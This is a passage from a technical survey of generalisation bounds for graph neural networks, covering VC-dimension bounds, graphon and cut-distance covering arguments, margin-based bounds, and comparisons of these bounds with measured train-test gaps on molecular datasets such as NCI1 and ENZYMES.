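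The same substitution works for a GNN with one layer. Suppose each node's attributes are all 0 except for a single 1, which marks the type of atom. Every sigmoid is then 1/(1 + M), where M is a product of at most Δ + 2 of the new variables, counted with repetitions. Multiplying the score by all nd denominators does not change its sign, because they are positive, and leaves a polynomial of degree at most nd(Δ + 2) + 1. Goldberg and Jerrum's formula gives

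$$D\le 2P\log_2\Big(8e\big(nd(\Delta+2)+1\big)\Big),$$

which grows only as the logarithm of graph size.

A lower bound of the same order follows from the graphs that Daniëls and Geerts used for their triangular activation. The difference between two steep, slightly offset sigmoids is close to 1 on a short interval and close to 0 elsewhere. A sigmoidal network of width two can therefore count the nodes of one chosen degree, as the triangular activation does, and shatter the same graphs. The table compares the bounds for this network, which has nine parameters and starts every node with the number 1.

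| Largest graph | Graphs it can shatter | Polynomial bound | Pfaffian leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nodes | at least 6 | 337 | 3.3 million |
| 1 million nodes | at least 19 | 816 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The VC dimension of this network is proportional to log n, so the n² in its Pfaffian bound comes entirely from the method of proof. The substitution fails from the second layer on, because the sigmoids there receive the first layer's outputs, which are not whole numbers. It also fails for real-valued attributes.

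For deeper networks, the gap between the known lower and upper bounds is wide. On graphs with a single node, a GNN is an ordinary feedforward network, so the lower bound of order P² for sigmoidal networks applies, compared with an upper bound of P⁴. The lower bound of order Pn from recurrent networks does not carry over to a fixed number of layers, because it relies on messages travelling the length of a path, and L layers carry them only L steps. It is therefore unknown whether the VC dimension of a sigmoidal GNN with two or more layers can grow faster than log n at fixed depth and width. No known lower bound combines graph size, depth and width.

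### Whether many colours help or hurt

D'Inverno and colleagues conclude that many colours within each graph make generalisation worse, while many colours across the training set improve it.

The first half is right about the worst case, since the VC dimension does increase with the colour count on Daniëls and Geerts' graphs.

In the VC inequality, m is the number of independent draws, so every training graph counts, even if it has the same colours as another. The argument for the second half mistakenly counts only graphs with different colours, on the grounds that graphs with the same colours are copies of one pattern. Carrasco and colleagues' Rademacher bound, √(c/m), increases with c, the number of groups that colour refinement can distinguish, so more variety weakens the guarantee for a fixed number of training graphs.

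The true gap can behave the same way. Suppose the graphs come from K equally likely patterns, each with a fixed label, and the training set has 10,000 graphs. A network memorises the label of every pattern it has seen and guesses on all others.

| Possible patterns K | Different patterns in training | Chance that a new graph is unfamiliar | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
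| 10,000 | about 6,300 | 37% | 18% |
| 100,000 | about 9,500 | 90% | 45% |

The training set with the most patterns has the largest gap because it comes from the most varied distribution. But when two training sets come from the same distribution, the one with more patterns helps the network more, because fewer patterns are missing from it.

### Graph transformers

D'Inverno and colleagues name graph transformers as a next step for their analysis. A transformer updates each item's vector with a weighted average over all the items, and computes the weights from learned similarity scores. In a graph transformer, the items are nodes, and the model uses edge information either as additional input or to restrict which nodes can attend to each other. The weights are usually computed with softmax, which applies an exponential to every score.

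Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, prove a VC bound of O(n⁴) for softmax transformers on sequences of n items, with the number of layers and parameters fixed. They apply Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem directly, because an ordinary feedforward network cannot simulate a general transformer. Each layer computes an exponential for every pair of items, so the number of exponentials is of order n², and the bound grows with the square of that number. The same count applies when the items are nodes of a graph and every node attends to every other. If nodes attend only to their neighbours, the number of exponentials is proportional to the number of edges, and on graphs of bounded degree the bound is again of order n².

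Dooley and colleagues give a lower bound of order n. Their construction uses a new encoding of the sequence positions for each function it computes, so it does not transfer directly to graphs, whose nodes have no order.

Replacing softmax with hard attention, in which each item attends only to the items with the highest score, again makes the dependence on size logarithmic. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove an upper bound of O(LP log(nP)) and a lower bound of order LP log(nP/L) for hard-attention transformers with ReLU units, where L is depth, P is the number of parameters and n is input length. Depth, parameters and the logarithm of length therefore multiply in these transformers. Once the ranking of the scores and the active pieces of the ReLU units are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the parameters. Finding the ranking takes about n³ comparisons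 per attention unit in each layer, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of this number. Yang and colleagues exclude softmax because it can easily simulate a logistic sigmoid, which would bring back the poor scaling of sigmoidal networks.

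## Bounds that use margins and distances between graphs, 2022 to 2025

Colour refinement usually distinguishes a graph of a thousand nodes from the same graph with one edge removed, so a bound based on the number of distinguishable graphs counts them separately. A network that averages over neighbours and has moderate weights gives the two graphs almost the same score. It can label them differently only if its threshold falls in the narrow gap between the scores. Several bounds published since 2022 therefore depend on the distances between graphs as well as on whether a network can distinguish them.

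### Graphs sampled from a few random models

In *Generalization Analysis of Message Passing Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs*, Maskey, Levie, Lee and Kutyniok assume that the graphs come from a small number of random models. A model consists of a space of positions, a function W(x, y) that gives the weight of the edge between positions x and y, and a function f(x) that gives the attributes of a node at x. To draw a graph, one picks a model and, independently, a number of nodes n, then places n nodes at random positions. All graphs from one model have the same label, but a class can have several models. The class "chair" might have one for office chairs and another for bar stools.

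The network takes averages over neighbours and in the readout. As n grows, these averages approach integrals over the space of positions, so the outputs for all graphs from one model approach a single value. Let J be the number of models, D the dimension of the space of positions, and suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. Apart from terms that shrink faster with n, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup\,(\text{gap})^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{2^J}{m}\Big(8\pi+C\;\mathbb E_n\Big[\frac{1+\log n}{n^{1/(D+1)}}\Big]\Big).$$

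The supremum is over all networks whose message and update functions have Lipschitz constants at most K. The gap shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of training graphs. The part that depends on the network also shrinks with graph size n, roughly as n^(−1/(2(D+1))).

Width and parameter count affect the bound only through K. Depth affects it through C, whose square root grows by a factor of about K²·w_max/w_min per layer, where w_max is the largest edge weight and w_min is the smallest average weight between one position and all the others. C therefore grows exponentially with depth unless training keeps K small.

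The term 8π does not depend on graph size. With 10,000 training graphs, it adds 0.10 to the bound on the gap for two models and 1.6 for ten models, which is enough to make the bound vacuous. The factor 2^J accounts for chance variation in how many training graphs come from each model, and it disappears if these numbers are fixed in the correct proportions.

The term shrinks slowly as n grows because the bound must hold for all the networks at once. The proof divides the space of positions into about r^(−D) cells of diameter r. Within a cell, a message varies by an amount of order r. The share of nodes that fall in a cell differs from its expected value by at most about 1/√n. The total error is of order r + r^(−D)/√n, and the two parts are equal when r = n^(−1/(2(D+1))). For positions on a line, the error is then of order n^(−1/4), so halving the term takes 16 times as many nodes. In three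 dimensions, it takes 256 times as many.

The measured error typically decays faster than the proof guarantees. The proof overestimates the error because most small cells hold few nodes, and their shares of the nodes deviate from the expected values by much less than 1/√n. Standard results on how quickly random points fill a space give rates of n^(−1/2) on a line and n^(−1/3) in three dimensions. These results apply because every layer averages Lipschitz functions of the position.

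A bound can fall with n even though VC bounds rise with n, because a VC bound has to hold for every distribution, including one concentrated on the graphs of Daniëls and Geerts, whose node degrees encode arbitrary labels. Under a mixture of J models, the network's output on a large graph depends on little beyond which model produced the graph. Unless scores are close to the threshold, the network can therefore produce only about 2^J labellings of a sample of any size. Shattering b graphs would take at least b models, and the factor 2^J would then make the bound vacuous.

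Most of the improvement thus comes from the assumption that a model determines the label. This assumption suits data whose classes differ in overall structure, but not large molecules whose toxicity depends on one group of five atoms, because five nodes hardly change an average over a thousand.

In an experiment with 100,000 random graphs of 50 nodes, the bound for a one-layer network was 0.089 on one pair of models and 0.133 on another. These are among the few values below 1 for any GNN bound. The bounds for two and three layers were larger but still orders of magnitude below the Rademacher and PAC-Bayesian bounds for the same networks.

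The edges in this model are weights between 0 and 1, and almost every pair of nodes can be joined. Maskey, Kutyniok and Levie (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Message Passing Networks on Mixture of Graphons*, replace the weights with random edges, so that nodes at x and y are joined with probability n^(−α)W(x, y). At α = 0 the average degree grows in proportion to n, and at α = 1 it stays constant. They also allow random perturbations of W and f. The term that depends on graph size becomes

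$$\frac{C}{m}\cdot\frac{1+\log n}{n^{1/(D+1)}}\cdot n^{2\alpha}.$$

The bound on the gap falls with n only if α is below 1/(2D + 2). For positions on a line (D = 1), the average degree then has to grow faster than n^(3/4), which is 1,000 for a graph of 10,000 nodes. Molecules correspond to α = 1, where the bound grows as n^(3/4) for D = 1. The result that larger graphs help therefore applies only to fairly dense graphs.

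### Balls in place of labellings

A second approach makes no assumption about how the graphs are generated. It requires a distance between graphs for which every network in the class is Lipschitz, meaning that the loss on two graphs with the same label differs by at most K times their distance. If κ(ε) balls of radius ε cover all the graphs, the loss varies by at most 2Kε within a ball. Apart from this error, a network's expected loss depends only on the probability of each ball, and its training loss depends only on how many training graphs fall in each ball.

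Rauchwerger and Levie (2025), in *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks*, give a clean form of the resulting bound. For c possible labels and a loss of size at most M, the argument shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;2K\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2\big(c\,\kappa(\varepsilon)\log 2+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{m}}.$$

The theorem has 2^c in place of c because it allows a graph to belong to several classes at once. The covering number κ(ε) replaces the VC dimension. Smaller balls reduce the first term and increase the second, so the best radius depends on m.

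Regular graphs without attributes make a simple example. Suppose the network divides each sum over neighbours by n and takes an average in the readout. All nodes of a regular graph have equal vectors, and each layer multiplies the incoming vector by the density t, the degree divided by n. The output depends only on t, so |t − t′| can serve as the distance between two graphs. The densities lie between 0 and 1, and 1/(2ε) balls of radius ε cover them. With 10,000 training graphs, two labels, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is:

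| Balls | Radius | Bound for K = 1 | Bound for K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 6.4 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

For example, a network has K = 32 if each of its five layers doubles the effect of a change in density. This requires smaller balls than K = 1, but the best bound is only about three times as large, because for this family it grows as the cube root of K/m. The bound does not depend on the number of nodes or parameters.

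Real collections of graphs vary in many ways besides density. If they vary in s independent ways, the number of balls is raised to the power s, so 25 balls become almost ten million when s = 5. How useful the method is therefore depends on how quickly κ(ε) grows as ε shrinks.

### The cut distance

Levie (2023), in *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks*, covers all graphs of all sizes at once. To compare graphs of different sizes, Levie draws the adjacency matrix of each as a pattern on the unit square, with an interval of length 1/n for each node. The result is a function W on the square, called a graphon, and the attributes become a function f on the interval from 0 to 1. The cut distance between (W, f) and (V, g) is

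$$\inf_{\varphi}\Big(\sup_{A,B}\Big|\int_{A\times B}(W-V^{\varphi})\Big|+\sup_{S}\Big|\int_{S}(f-g^{\varphi})\Big|\Big),$$

where φ rearranges the second graph to match the first as closely as possible. The first part compares, for any two groups of nodes A and B, how many edges run between them as a share of all n² pairs. Removing one edge from a graph changes this share by at most 2/n².

The cover comes from the weak regularity lemma of Frieze and Kannan. Every graph, whatever its size, is within ε of a block model, in which the nodes form groups and the edge density between two nodes depends only on their groups. The number of groups needed depends on ε but not on the graph. Covering all the graphs then amounts to listing the block models with rounded densities. For any c > 1 and small enough ε, Levie obtains

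$$\kappa(\varepsilon)=2^{k^2},\qquad k=\big\lceil 2^{2c/\varepsilon^2}\big\rceil.$$

With c close to 1 and ε = 0.1, k is about 2²⁰⁰, and the number of balls is 2 to the power of 2⁴⁰⁰. The bound approaches zero for every distribution as m grows, but extremely slowly. Inverting the formula gives a rate of 1/√(log log m), slightly slower than the 1/log log √m that Maskey and colleagues quote. Extrapolated to large radii, the formula gives a usable ε of 0.96 for a million training graphs and 0.70 for 10⁸⁰.

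Rauchwerger and Levie reduced Levie's original bound from one proportional to κ/√m to one proportional to √(κ/m). This lowers the number of training graphs required from about κ² to about κ, but for ε = 0.1 the exponent of that number only falls from 2⁴⁰¹ to 2⁴⁰⁰. It matters more in practice that their extensions also cover directed graphs, attributes with several coordinates, networks with a readout, and labels that the graph does not fully determine.

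The networks in these theorems use normalised sums, which divide the sum over neighbours by n. The networks' Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with the number of layers and polynomially with the other constants. A layer that doubles K halves the required radius of the balls, which raises k to its fourth power. Because k is in the exponent of κ, depth loosens the bound far more here than in the example with regular graphs.

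Levie names the slow rate as the main limitation and suggests looking for smaller spaces that still contain most real data. The distance also captures little of the structure of sparse graphs. A graph of 1,000 nodes with three neighbours each is at distance 0.003 from the graph with no edges, since only 0.3 per cent of the entries in its adjacency matrix are 1. Normalised sums make the network similarly insensitive to this structure, because they shrink the message each node receives to 3/1,000 of the average of its neighbours' vectors. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) addresses this case with graphops, which generalise graphons to include the limits of sparse graphs.

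Covering numbers often give loose bounds, even when the distance suits the data. *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* (2026) acknowledges that they are generally suboptimal, but says it uses them for node prediction because the random graph itself varies, which Rademacher methods do not handle well.

### Distances between computation trees

The cut distance also separates graphs that a GNN cannot. In a complete bipartite graph with two equal halves, each node is joined to exactly half of all the nodes, and the same can be true of a random regular graph. Without attributes, a GNN gives both graphs the same output, but for large graphs their cut distance is about 1/8. A cover in the cut distance therefore uses extra balls to separate graphs that no network in the class can tell apart.

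Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2024), in *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs*, avoid this by comparing computation trees. They describe a node by its attribute, the distribution of its neighbours' attributes, the distribution of the neighbours' own descriptions, and so on for L levels. The distance between two nodes is the difference between their attributes plus, at each level, the least total movement needed to turn one neighbour distribution into the other. The distance between two graphs is the least total movement needed to turn one graph's distribution of nodes into the other's. They call this the DIDM mover's distance, after "distributions of iterated degree measures".

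For regular graphs without attributes and L = 1, the distance equals |t − t′|, which is the distance used in the example above. The complete bipartite graph and the random regular graph are at distance zero for every L. An algorithm can compute the distance in time of order L·n⁵·log n.

Rauchwerger and colleagues prove that networks with normalised sums give similar outputs on graphs that are close in this distance. The outputs are Lipschitz in the distance, with a constant that depends on the number of layers and the Lipschitz constants of the functions the networks use. Conversely, if all networks up to a certain depth and Lipschitz constant give nearly equal outputs on two graphs, the graphs are close in this distance. The researchers also measured the distances between a graph with no communities and 50 random graphs of 30 nodes, across which two communities gradually merged. The distances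 correlated strongly with the differences between the outputs of untrained networks.

The space of graphs is compact in this distance, so finitely many balls of any given radius cover it, and a bound of the same form as Levie's holds for every distribution. The theorem gives no rate at which κ grows. For the full space of tree distributions, many of which come from no graph, κ grows faster with each added layer. This is because the number of balls needed to cover the distributions on a space is roughly exponential in the number needed to cover the space itself, and each layer adds another level of distributions. Depth therefore affects both K and κ. As the authors note, the theory is again meaningful only for dense graphs.

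*Covered Forest* (Vasileiou, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to other forms of aggregation and other loss functions. Its forest distance suits plain sums over neighbours. The distance matches the computation trees of two graphs node by node, with blank nodes where a branch is missing, and adds up the differences between matched attributes. A changed attribute counts each time it occurs in a tree, which can be about Δ^L times if the maximum degree is Δ. Depth and degree therefore affect the bound through the distance as well as through K.

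They also limit the number of nodes, which makes the covers much smaller than Levie's. Let N be the number of graphs with n nodes that colour refinement can distinguish from one another. The survey by Vasileiou and colleagues covers these graphs with N/(k + 1) balls of radius 8k/n², where k is a whole number. When k = 0, each ball contains only one of these graphs, so the approach reduces to the earlier counting method.

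Adding or removing one edge moves a graph by a distance of order 1/n², and a series of such steps can turn any graph into any other. The graphs therefore form a connected network, with each step linking two graphs. In any connected network of N points, N/(k + 1) points can be chosen so that every point is within k steps of a chosen one, so N/(k + 1) balls with a radius of k steps are enough to cover all N graphs.

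How much this helps depends on K. There are 274,668 graphs with nine nodes and no attributes. For a million training graphs and K = 1, the inequality above gives a bound of 0.87 if each graph has its own ball. Allowing one edge change within each ball lowers the bound to 0.81, but allowing two raises it to 0.90. On graphs of 20 nodes, k = 5 gives a radius of 0.1, but this only divides the roughly 10³⁸ graphs by six, which is too small a reduction to help in practice. For some families of graphs, the cover shrinks from N to about N/n.

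However, the inequality only requires a cover of the graphs that can occur in the data. A collection of closely related molecules may need far fewer balls than the set of all graphs of the same size, which would make the bound smaller.

### Margins and expressive power

Distances between graphs also explain how a more expressive network can generalise better. Greater expressive power weakens the VC guarantee, yet in many experiments, adding information about small subgraphs improves predictions with the same training set. Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, explain this by the margin between the classes.

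They represent each graph by a vector, for example the number of nodes of each colour in every round of colour refinement, and separate the classes with a hyperplane. The margin γ is now a distance between points and the hyperplane, whereas in the 2020 Rademacher bound it was a difference between predicted probabilities. If all the vectors lie in a ball of radius r and every one is at least γ from the hyperplane, the VC dimension is of order

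$$\frac{r^2}{\gamma^2},$$

whatever the number of coordinates. Alon and colleagues proved this in 2021 for points in general, and Franks and colleagues derived matching upper and lower bounds for vectors from colour refinement and for the corresponding GNNs.

The upper bound has a short proof when the ball is centred at the origin and the hyperplane passes through the origin. Suppose b vectors x₁, …, x_b can be separated with margin γ for every choice of labels yᵢ = ±1. For each choice, some unit vector w satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for all i. Adding these b inequalities shows that Σyᵢxᵢ has length at least bγ. If the labels are random, its average squared length is Σ|xᵢ|², which is at most br². Hence b²γ² ≤ br², so b ≤ r²/γ². Perpendicular vectors of length r reach this limit.

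For vectors of colour counts, r can grow with both graph size and depth. The counts in each round add up to n, so the vector for one round has Euclidean length at most n. Joining the initial vector to those from L rounds gives a vector of length at most n√(L + 1). For a fixed margin γ, the VC bound is therefore of order (L + 1)n²/γ². But larger graphs and more rounds can also increase the margin by moving the classes further apart.

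The cycle of ten nodes and the pair of five-node cycles show both effects. Colour refinement gives them identical vectors, so no hyperplane can separate them. Suppose each node also has an attribute that records whether it lies on a cycle of length five. With L = 3, the two vectors are then perpendicular. Their length r is still 20, but the margin γ rises from zero to 14.1, so the ratio r²/γ² is 2. With more rounds, r and γ both grow as √(L + 1), so the ratio stays at 2 for any depth.

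Greater expressive power can also reduce the margin. Suppose that under a finer test, no two of 100 training graphs share a colour. Their vectors are then perpendicular to one another, and if each has length r, the largest margin for any labelling is r/10. The ratio of r² to the squared margin is 100, the number of training graphs, so the classifier could have memorised any labels. A coarser test that gave the graphs of each class similar colours would leave a much wider margin. Extra information helps if it moves the two classes apart by more than it spreads out the graphs within each class.

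The ability to distinguish graphs does not by itself guarantee generalisation. Franks and colleagues construct distributions in which colour refinement separates every pair of graphs with different labels, yet no classifier does better than chance outside the training set. They also prove that gradient flow, gradient descent with infinitely small steps, pushes a GNN's weights towards the solution with the largest margin, which connects the bound to how training selects a network.

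The margin on the training graphs is informative about new graphs only if they resemble the training graphs. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) finds that more expressive GNNs may generalise worse unless more training data or a smaller distance between the training and test graphs offsets their extra complexity.

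## The bounds compared with measured gaps

Several of the papers behind these bounds also report the measured gap between training and test accuracy. These measurements make it possible to check whether a bound is below 1, ranks networks in the right order, and changes with depth and graph size as the gap does. Each property has to be checked separately, because a vacuous bound, one that is not below 1, may still rank networks correctly.

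### One network on NCI1

NCI1 is a collection of 4,110 molecules tested in the laboratory for activity against lung cancer cells. The largest has 111 atoms, and the atoms carry 37 different labels. This example uses the standard network with three layers of width 32, trained on 90 per cent of the molecules (3,699), and assumes that no atom has more than four neighbours.

The first layer has 2,400 parameters, the other two have 2,080 each, and the final step has 33, so P = 6,593. With the logistic sigmoid, the network has 10,657 units on the largest molecule, and the 2024 bound of D'Inverno and colleagues limits the VC dimension to (6,593 × 10,657)², or 4.9 × 10¹⁵. With ReLU, the 2023 rate LP log(puP) is about 400,000 if every atom of the largest molecule has its own colour. Solving the inequality in the proof, with its constants, gives 370,000.

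Both values exceed the number of training graphs, so the theory cannot rule out that the class can produce every labelling of the sample, and the VC inequality gives a bound of about 1.2 in both cases. A fairer comparison is the number of training graphs at which each bound falls below 1.

The norm bounds of 2020 and 2021 depend on the weights. The table uses orthogonal weight matrices, sets all spectral norms and the margin to 1, and uses a width of 37 because the width in the theorems must also cover the input dimension. These choices make the bounds look tighter than they are. In the 2020 theorem, for instance, the margin is a difference between two probabilities, which is always below 1 for sigmoid outputs.

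| Bound | Value with 3,699 graphs | Training graphs needed for a value below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| VC, logistic sigmoid, 2024 | 1.2 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| VC, ReLU, 2023 | 1.2 | 2 million |
| Rademacher, ReLU, 2020 | 17,500 | 1.8 trillion |
| PAC-Bayesian, message passing, 2021 | 11,000 | 440 billion |
| PAC-Bayesian, convolutional, 2021 | 3,300 | 41 billion |
| The same without its degree factor | 300 | 330 million |
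| Count of networks with 32-bit weights | 4.4 | 73,000 |
| Distinguishable graphs in the sample, 2025 | 1.06 | depends on how many graphs repeat |
| **Measured gap** | **0.16** | |

The measured gap comes from Morris and colleagues, who trained three-layer ReLU networks of width 64 on random samples of 90 per cent of NCI1. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 99.8 per cent on the training molecules and 83.5 per cent on the rest. Their networks were twice as wide as the one in the table, had no biases, and ended in a small two-layer network instead of a linear step.

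None of the bounds is close to the measured gaps. For the VC inequality to guarantee a gap of at most 16 points with this many molecules, the VC dimension would have to be about 5. The bound based on distinguishable graphs, √(c/m), is the smallest, but only because it can never be much larger than 1. Colour refinement separates the 4,110 molecules into 4,039 groups, so c is nearly equal to m.

A held-out test set gives a much better guarantee than the bounds in the table. With 411 test molecules, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 95 per cent probability, the expected error is at most 6 points above the test error, which here means below 23 per cent. Nobody therefore needs the bounds to certify a trained network. If they are useful, it is because they show what makes the gap larger or smaller.

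### Width and the fit to the training data

Morris and colleagues tested how the number of parameters affects the gap by training five-layer networks of four widths on six datasets, with 500 passes through the training data for each network. One of the datasets, ENZYMES, contains protein graphs in six classes.

| Width | ENZYMES training | ENZYMES test | Gap | NCI1 training | NCI1 test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
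| 4 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 5.7 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 76.8 | 41.7 | 35.1 | 88.4 | 76.1 | 12.3 |
| 256 | 98.2 | 54.7 | 43.5 | 99.8 | 81.8 | 18.0 |
| 1,024 | 99.8 | 54.3 | 45.5 | 99.8 | 80.5 | 19.3 |

The gap grows with width, which is consistent with the VC bounds, but mostly because training accuracy improves. Test accuracy improves too. On NCI1, the network of width 4 has the smallest gap and the worst test accuracy. A small gap alone is therefore no reason to prefer a network, because error on new molecules depends on both the training error and the gap.

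The last two rows are more informative because both networks fit the training data almost perfectly. Increasing the width from 256 to 1,024 raises the number of parameters on NCI1 from about 540,000 to 8.5 million and the ReLU bound more than fifteenfold. The measured gap changes by between −1.1 and +2.0 points across the six datasets. Morris and colleagues note that the gap stops growing once training accuracy is nearly perfect, but their bound does not account for this.

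### Depth and the number of distinguishable graphs

In a second experiment, they fixed the width at 64, varied the number of layers from zero to six, and counted how many graphs in each dataset colour refinement can tell apart after the same number of rounds. The gaps below are differences between the average accuracies. (For ENZYMES with two layers, the published table lists a gap of 39.9, which doesn't match the accuracies beside it.)

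| Layers | NCI1 groups | NCI1 training | Gap | ENZYMES groups | ENZYMES training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,889 | 74.5 | 6.6 | 385 | 40.7 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 3,906 | 92.0 | 13.4 | 595 | 66.7 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 4,027 | 98.3 | 17.8 | 595 | 93.5 | 30.8 |
| 3 | 4,039 | 99.8 | 16.3 | 595 | 98.0 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 4,039 | 99.8 | 16.6 | 595 | 99.8 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 4,039 | 99.8 | 15.7 | 595 | 98.9 | 41.9 |
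| 6 | 4,039 | 99.6 | 16.2 | 595 | 99.4 | 45.4 |

On NCI1, the gap and the number of groups level off at about the same depth. On MUTAGENICITY, a set of 4,337 molecules, both level off at three layers. Morris and colleagues conclude that the results largely confirm their theory, in which the VC dimension of very wide networks equals the number of distinguishable graphs.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. The number of groups cannot exceed the number of graphs in the dataset, and training accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so both must stop rising at some depth. On ENZYMES they stop at different depths, so it is possible to see which one the gap follows. The number of groups reaches its final value after one round, when the gap is 14 points. The gap then nearly triples, to 39 points at three layers, while training accuracy rises from 67 to 98 per cent. After that, the gap varies by only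 a few points, and one error changes the test accuracy by 1.7 points because each test set has only 60 graphs.

Once the network fits the training molecules, depth has little effect on the gap. On NCI1, the gap is 16.3 points with three layers and 16.2 with six. The ReLU bound, which is roughly proportional to LP, more than quadruples over the same range. Bounds with a factor of CΔ per layer, such as the 2020 bound for ReLU networks, grow much faster than that unless the weight norms shrink as layers are added.

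### A gap near zero

The results on MCF-7, a set of 27,770 compounds, appear to contradict the theory. Colour refinement separates more than 27,000 of the compounds after three rounds, yet the generalisation gap stays between −0.2 and 0.1 points at every depth.

The reason may be that the networks nearly always predicted the same class. From zero layers to six, their accuracies were between 91.7 and 92.3 per cent on both the training and the test compounds, as they would be if about 92 per cent of the compounds belonged to that class. Morris and colleagues do not give the class shares, but their width experiment supports this reading. A five-layer network of width 16 reached a training accuracy of 96.0 per cent in that experiment, compared with 92.1 per cent for the five-layer network of width 64 in the depth experiment. A wider network can represent everything that a narrower one can, so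 training had clearly not found the best weights for the width-64 network. At widths 256 and 1,024, training accuracies were above 99 per cent and the gap was about 6 points.

The near-zero gap is therefore not evidence of good generalisation. It doesn't refute the bound either, because the bound only limits how large the gap can be.

### The same molecules with more atoms

Few experiments on graph classification vary graph size while keeping the task fixed. The datasets of Morris and colleagues contain one such comparison. MCF-7H has the same number of compounds as MCF-7 but includes their hydrogen atoms, which raises the average number of nodes from 26.4 to 47.3. The average number of edges also rises by 20.9, because each hydrogen adds one bond.

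| Width | Gap on MCF-7 | Gap on MCF-7H |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 256 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 1,024 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

The graphs are 79 per cent larger, but the gap is nearly the same. If the largest graph grows in the same proportion as the average, the sigmoidal bound rises 3.2-fold because it has a factor of n². The ReLU bound changes by only a few per cent because the colour count appears in a logarithm. The measurements fit the logarithmic bound much better than the quadratic one, though these networks used ReLU, for which nobody has claimed a quadratic bound. The test is also mild, since the rest of a molecule largely determines where its hydrogens are. A dataset whose larger graphs contained more independent structure could behave differently.

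### Smooth activations and colours

D'Inverno and colleagues ran experiments with tanh and arctangent networks, which their bound covers. They used NCI1, PROTEINS and PTC-MR, a set of 344 chemicals tested for whether they cause cancer in rats. They varied the number of layers from two to six at a width of 32, and the width from 8 to 128 with three layers. They trained each network ten times, for 500 passes each time, and plotted the gap during training.

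D'Inverno and colleagues correctly describe the way the gap changes with depth and width as "consistent with the bounds", but few results would be inconsistent with them. On NCI1, their bound rises by a factor of 73 between two layers and six, and by a factor of 1.9 million between widths 8 and 128. A gap in accuracy can never exceed 100 points, so it cannot grow at anything like these rates, and the experiment can only confirm that the gap and the bound move in the same direction. D'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formula linking the VC dimension to the gap, and say that one would be much more informative.

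To test the effect of colours, they trained a four-layer network of width 16 for 2,000 passes on each of their four groups of NCI1 molecules, and again found the gap consistent with their theorem. The groups differ less than the design intended:

| Group | Nodes per molecule | Colours per molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 29.8 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 30.9 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 15.9 |

Only the fourth group has clearly fewer colours. It consists of the most symmetrical molecules, which may be easier or harder to classify for chemical reasons unrelated to VC dimension. Merging some atom labels in randomly chosen molecules would be a cleaner test, because it would reduce the number of colours without changing the chemistry.

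### Norm bounds on trained networks

Norm bounds can in principle be tighter than VC bounds because they use the trained weights. Liao and colleagues calculated their PAC-Bayesian bound and the 2020 Rademacher bound for trained networks of width 128, and they call both vacuous. On PROTEINS, their bound was about 4,700 with one message-passing layer and 4 billion with three. On COLLAB, the collection of social networks, it rose from 260 million to 3 × 10¹⁷.

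The new bound was smaller than the older Rademacher bound in nearly every case, but its advantage shrank with depth. On the densest random graphs, the Rademacher bound was 39 times as large as the new one with one layer and only 1.5 times as large with seven. On the sparsest, the Rademacher bound was slightly smaller at seven layers.

The bound can also be compared exactly with the gap on these random graphs, though the paper does not do this. Liao and colleagues gave each graph a label of 0 or 1 at random, so every network has an expected error of one half. The gap is therefore one half minus the training error and cannot exceed 50 percentage points at any depth. On the sparsest graphs, the PAC-Bayesian bound rises from 4.8 million with one layer to 2 × 10²⁰ with seven, an increase of more than 13 orders of magnitude with no corresponding growth in the gap.

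One comparison is more favourable to the norm bounds. PROTEINS and the sparsest random graphs have the same maximum degree, 25, but with one layer the PAC-Bayesian bound is about 1,000 times larger on the random graphs. The smaller training set, 180 graphs instead of 1,002, explains a factor of 2.4, and nearly all the rest must come from the weights. This is encouraging, since fitting random labels should take larger or more delicately balanced weights than fitting real ones. However, Liao and colleagues trained four times as long on the random labels, which can also increase the norms.

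Ju and colleagues reported in 2023 that their bounds, which use the spectral norm of the diffusion matrix, are much smaller on real graphs than earlier bounds. They also found that a measurement based on the Hessian of the trained network correlates closely with the observed gap. But their theorem replaces the Hessian with a product of norms, so the guaranteed bound is much further from the gap than the measurement is. Wang and colleagues object that such second-derivative quantities are hard to estimate in practice.

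### Why the values are so large

A VC bound does not depend on the labels. If someone shuffled the labels of the NCI1 molecules, a network that memorised them would have a gap of about 50 points instead of 16, but every VC bound would stay the same, as would the bound based on distinguishable graphs. Any bound of this kind has to be large enough for the shuffled labels too, so it cannot explain why the gap is 16 points.

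The bounds also cover every network in the class, which has a similar effect, since a rich enough class includes networks that are right on the training graphs and wrong on most new ones. A better proof cannot remove this problem, because the bound has to hold for such networks even if gradient descent would never reach them.

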